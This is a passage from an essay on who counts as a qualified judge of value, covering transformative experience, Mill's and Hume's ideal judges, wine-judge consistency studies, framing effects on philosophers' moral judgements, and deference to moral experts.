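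Testimony can help with that question too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed and could swallow only puréed food. She ran a psychotherapy practice, made art with her mouth, travelled, and took her blender to restaurants so that she could eat lobster with friends. An outsider may never have imagined that she could do these things, and can check whether she did them even while doubting her when she says she was happy.

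### Choices that change the person who makes them

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot evaluate some experiences before having them. In her best-known example, someone has a single chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already done it say that they love their new lives but that a human could not understand what it is like. Paul thinks having a first child is similar, because it teaches people something they could not have learned any other way and may also change what they care about.

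The usual theory of rational choice tells people to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Paul argues that people without children cannot do this when deciding whether to have a child, because they do not know what having a child of their own would be like for them and so cannot give it a value.

Richard Pettigrew and others reply that people can be uncertain about values, just as they are about facts. Suppose 70 of 100 similar parents are glad they had children and 30 are not. If someone counts a good result as +10 and a bad one as −15, the expected value of having children is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15, or +2.5. Paul objects that this makes an intimate decision depend on statistics about strangers. She suggests people ask themselves whether they want to discover what the new life is like.

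Other people's reports are also hard to use, because the experience has changed the people who give them. If becoming a vampire makes everyone love being one, however bad the life is, vampires' enthusiasm is no evidence that the life is good (its likelihood ratio is 1). Elizabeth Harman has similarly argued that a woman who had a baby at fourteen may be glad she did, because she loves that child, even if waiting would have been wiser. A parent's regret is stronger evidence than a parent's delight, because love and custom both discourage parents from feeling or admitting regret.

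### Mill's and Hume's qualified judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both clearly prefer it. He believed that these people would choose the pleasures of the intellect over those of the body, and that a fool who disagreed with Socrates would do so because he knew only one side of the question.

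Mill knew that some people who have experienced both higher and bodily pleasures choose the bodily ones. He replied that many of them give in to temptation, and that others have lost their capacity for the higher pleasures through neglect. This may be true of some people, but if Mill disqualifies everyone who disagrees, his test can never prove him wrong. It is also unclear who has experienced both kinds well enough to judge. A professor who gave up dancing at twenty may know as little about what dancing means to a dancer as the dancer knows about philosophy. People may also prefer opera because they grew up with it, or because they like to be seen at the opera house.

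The test has a similar problem with disability. People who become disabled as adults have lived both with and without a disability, and on average they rate their lives lower than they did before. This counts against Barnes's view, but their ratings may also reflect the loss of plans they had made around their earlier abilities. People born with a disability haven't had that loss, but they know only one of the lives that Mill would have them compare.

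David Hume argued in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that a good critic needs good sense, fine perception, practice, experience comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. He held that the joint verdict of such critics is the true standard of taste.

Hume illustrated fine perception with a story adapted from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen tasted wine from a barrel. Both thought it good, but one noticed a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everybody laughed at them until someone emptied the barrel and found an old key on a leather strap at the bottom. The key proved that both men could detect what others missed, but nothing found in the barrel could have shown that they were right to call the wine good.

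Hume's account can look circular. If good works are those that good critics admire, and we recognise good critics by their admiration for good works, neither helps us to find the other. Hume can partly answer this objection, because we can often check whether critics have practised, compared works and avoided bias without deciding which works are good. He also appeals to works such as Homer's, which have pleased readers in very different societies for two thousand years.

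Jerrold Levinson raised a different objection by asking why people who are happy with what they enjoy should care what ideal critics like. One answer is that the critics may lead them to something they will enjoy more, and they can test this by trying it. Hume accepted that critics cannot settle every difference in taste. For example, a man may prefer Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at either age.

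### Pouring the same wine three times

Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested whether wine judges were consistent, which didn't require deciding which wines were good. The competition had 65 to 70 expert judges, who worked in panels of four. Between 2005 and 2008, each panel tasted a set of 30 wines that included three samples poured from the same bottle. Only about 10% of judges kept all three samples within one medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine medals ranging from bronze to gold.

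The judges still did better than guessing. If each sample had an equal chance of gold, silver, bronze or no medal, all three samples of a wine would land in the same group about 6% of the time, and the same wine would receive both a bronze and a gold about 28% of the time. So experts could taste a difference between wines, but many could not reliably place a wine on the competition's scale. They were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked, so an expert's warning about a bad bottle may deserve more trust than a recommendation.

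A judge's consistency can be tested without knowing which medal a wine deserves, because a judge who gives the same wine a bronze and a gold cannot be right both times. Consistency also limits accuracy. Suppose a judge's scores for two glasses from the same bottle correlate at 0.5, and the errors in the two scores are independent. Then the correlation between the scores and the wine's true quality, if it has one, cannot exceed the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. Clinical psychologists lost accuracy in the same way when they weighed the same facts differently from one patient to the next.

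Consistent judges can still be wrong. A judge who gives every wine a silver medal is perfectly consistent, and so is one who always rewards sugar. A test of consistency can identify judges who deserve less weight, but it cannot show that the rest have good taste. Competitions could still use the test, since *Wine stars and bars* notes in its summary of earlier research that some judges are more reliable than others.

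### Whether philosophers judge moral cases more consistently

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman applied the same idea to ethics. If professional philosophers are better at judging moral questions, irrelevant details should affect them less than they affect other people. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they gave philosophers, other academics and non-academics pairs of moral puzzles in different orders. In one pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can save them either by switching the trolley to a track where it will kill one person, or by pushing one person into its path.

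People who read about the push first were more likely to judge the two actions equally bad or good. The order affected the philosophers about as much as everyone else. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, such as whether killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. What they learned from the first puzzle cannot easily explain this, because everyone had read both puzzles by then.

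Their second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), also tested the effect of wording. Participants chose between a safe and a risky way to respond to a deadly threat. Some read how many people each choice would save, and others read how many would die, though the outcomes were the same. Philosophers were as susceptible to the wording as other academics. Making people wait and think about other ways to describe the case did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues, or had already held a stable opinion about them, were no less susceptible.

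Defenders of philosophical expertise can say that philosophers are good at building and criticising arguments over months, a skill that the questionnaires in these experiments do not test. But moral arguments often start from judgements about cases like these, and the order in which a philosopher reads the cases may change those judgements. The results are a reason to give little extra weight to a philosopher's first reaction, and more to an argument that other people can examine.

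### Deferring to moral experts

Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that moral philosophers should be better than most people at reaching sound moral conclusions. They are practised at spotting bad arguments, they understand moral concepts, and they can spend their working lives gathering facts and thinking about a problem. Someone with a full-time job who has to decide about a dying parent's treatment may have only a few days. If such expertise exists, refusing to use it seems as unreasonable as ignoring a good doctor, especially when someone else would suffer from a mistake.

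It is hard to know whom to trust on moral questions. Goldman's advice to look at track records offers little help because, as Sarah McGrath has pointed out, we have no independent way to check a moral expert's answers. If we trusted thinkers because they condemned slavery while most people around them accepted it, we would be judging their records by our own moral beliefs, and a defender of slavery would have judged them differently.

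Other objections apply even if the expert is right. Alison Hills imagines a woman called Eleanor who has always enjoyed eating meat, realises that it raises moral questions, and accepts a friend's word that it is wrong. Hills thinks Eleanor could know that eating meat is wrong without understanding why. She might be unable to explain her decision or work out what to do about leather shoes. Hills also thinks that doing the right thing for reasons one understands is part of being a good person.

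This is a good reason for Eleanor to keep thinking, but a weaker reason for her to ignore her friend in the meantime. Suppose she would choose rightly 60% of the time by herself and 80% with her friend's advice. Anyone harmed by her mistakes would want her to take the advice now and understand it later. In practice, nobody can measure those percentages, but if an adviser gives reasons that Eleanor can check, she can use them even without knowing how reliable the adviser is in general.

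### Experience as evidence in ethics

Sophie Grace Chappell thinks philosophers have been looking for moral evidence in too few places. Her *Ethical Evidence, Ethical Experience, and Shamelessness* criticises the idea that ethics should collect moral data points and then find a theory to fit them, which she considers a poor description even of science. She would also count epiphanies as evidence, meaning moments when something's value strikes or overwhelms a person, much as beauty does. She would add stories too, especially those people tell about their own lives.

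Chappell's main example is American slavery. If slave owners say that being bought, beaten or separated from their children did slaves no real harm, the slaves are uniquely placed to contradict them. She holds that the slaves' testimony should normally override the owners'. She argues that transgender people should have similar priority in debates about their lives, where she thinks others mostly talk to one another about them.

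The slavery example is convincing partly because almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to inflict such suffering for profit, so once the slaves establish how much they suffered, the moral conclusion follows. Govier's warning that suffering does not make someone an authority on what should be done applies more to cases where people also disagree about the principle.

Chappell makes an exception for slaves who had come to identify with their oppressors and might deny that they had been harmed. Barnes rejects a similar explanation of why some disabled people are content. She asks for independent evidence that a condition is bad before anyone explains away a person's satisfaction with it, which suggests a way to tell the two cases apart. There is plenty of such evidence about slavery, including the many people who risked their lives to escape. The evidence about disability is mixed and varies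 by condition.

Epiphanies are harder to assess. In a comment on Chappell's essay, the philosopher Tom Hurka asked how being struck by a value differs from having a moral intuition, which Chappell distrusts as a source of knowledge. People who rely on intuitions usually admit that their intuitions can be mistaken and may only reflect what their community believes. Hurka worried that saying someone is "presented with" a value implies that the value is really there. People who convert to a cruel cause can also have an overwhelming experience, so the force of an experience is not enough to show that it revealed something true.

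Another reader contrasted ethics with medicine. A doctor who took a plague vaccine back to the fourteenth century would soon convince people because it worked, whereas someone who brought back a better morality could not count on proving it that way. A third reader asked whether trans women should compete in women's sport. People on both sides say that the other side's preferred rule would harm them. Both may describe their own experience accurately, and their stories can show the harm each rule would do. Choosing between the rules still requires a view about fairness that neither side can get from experience alone.
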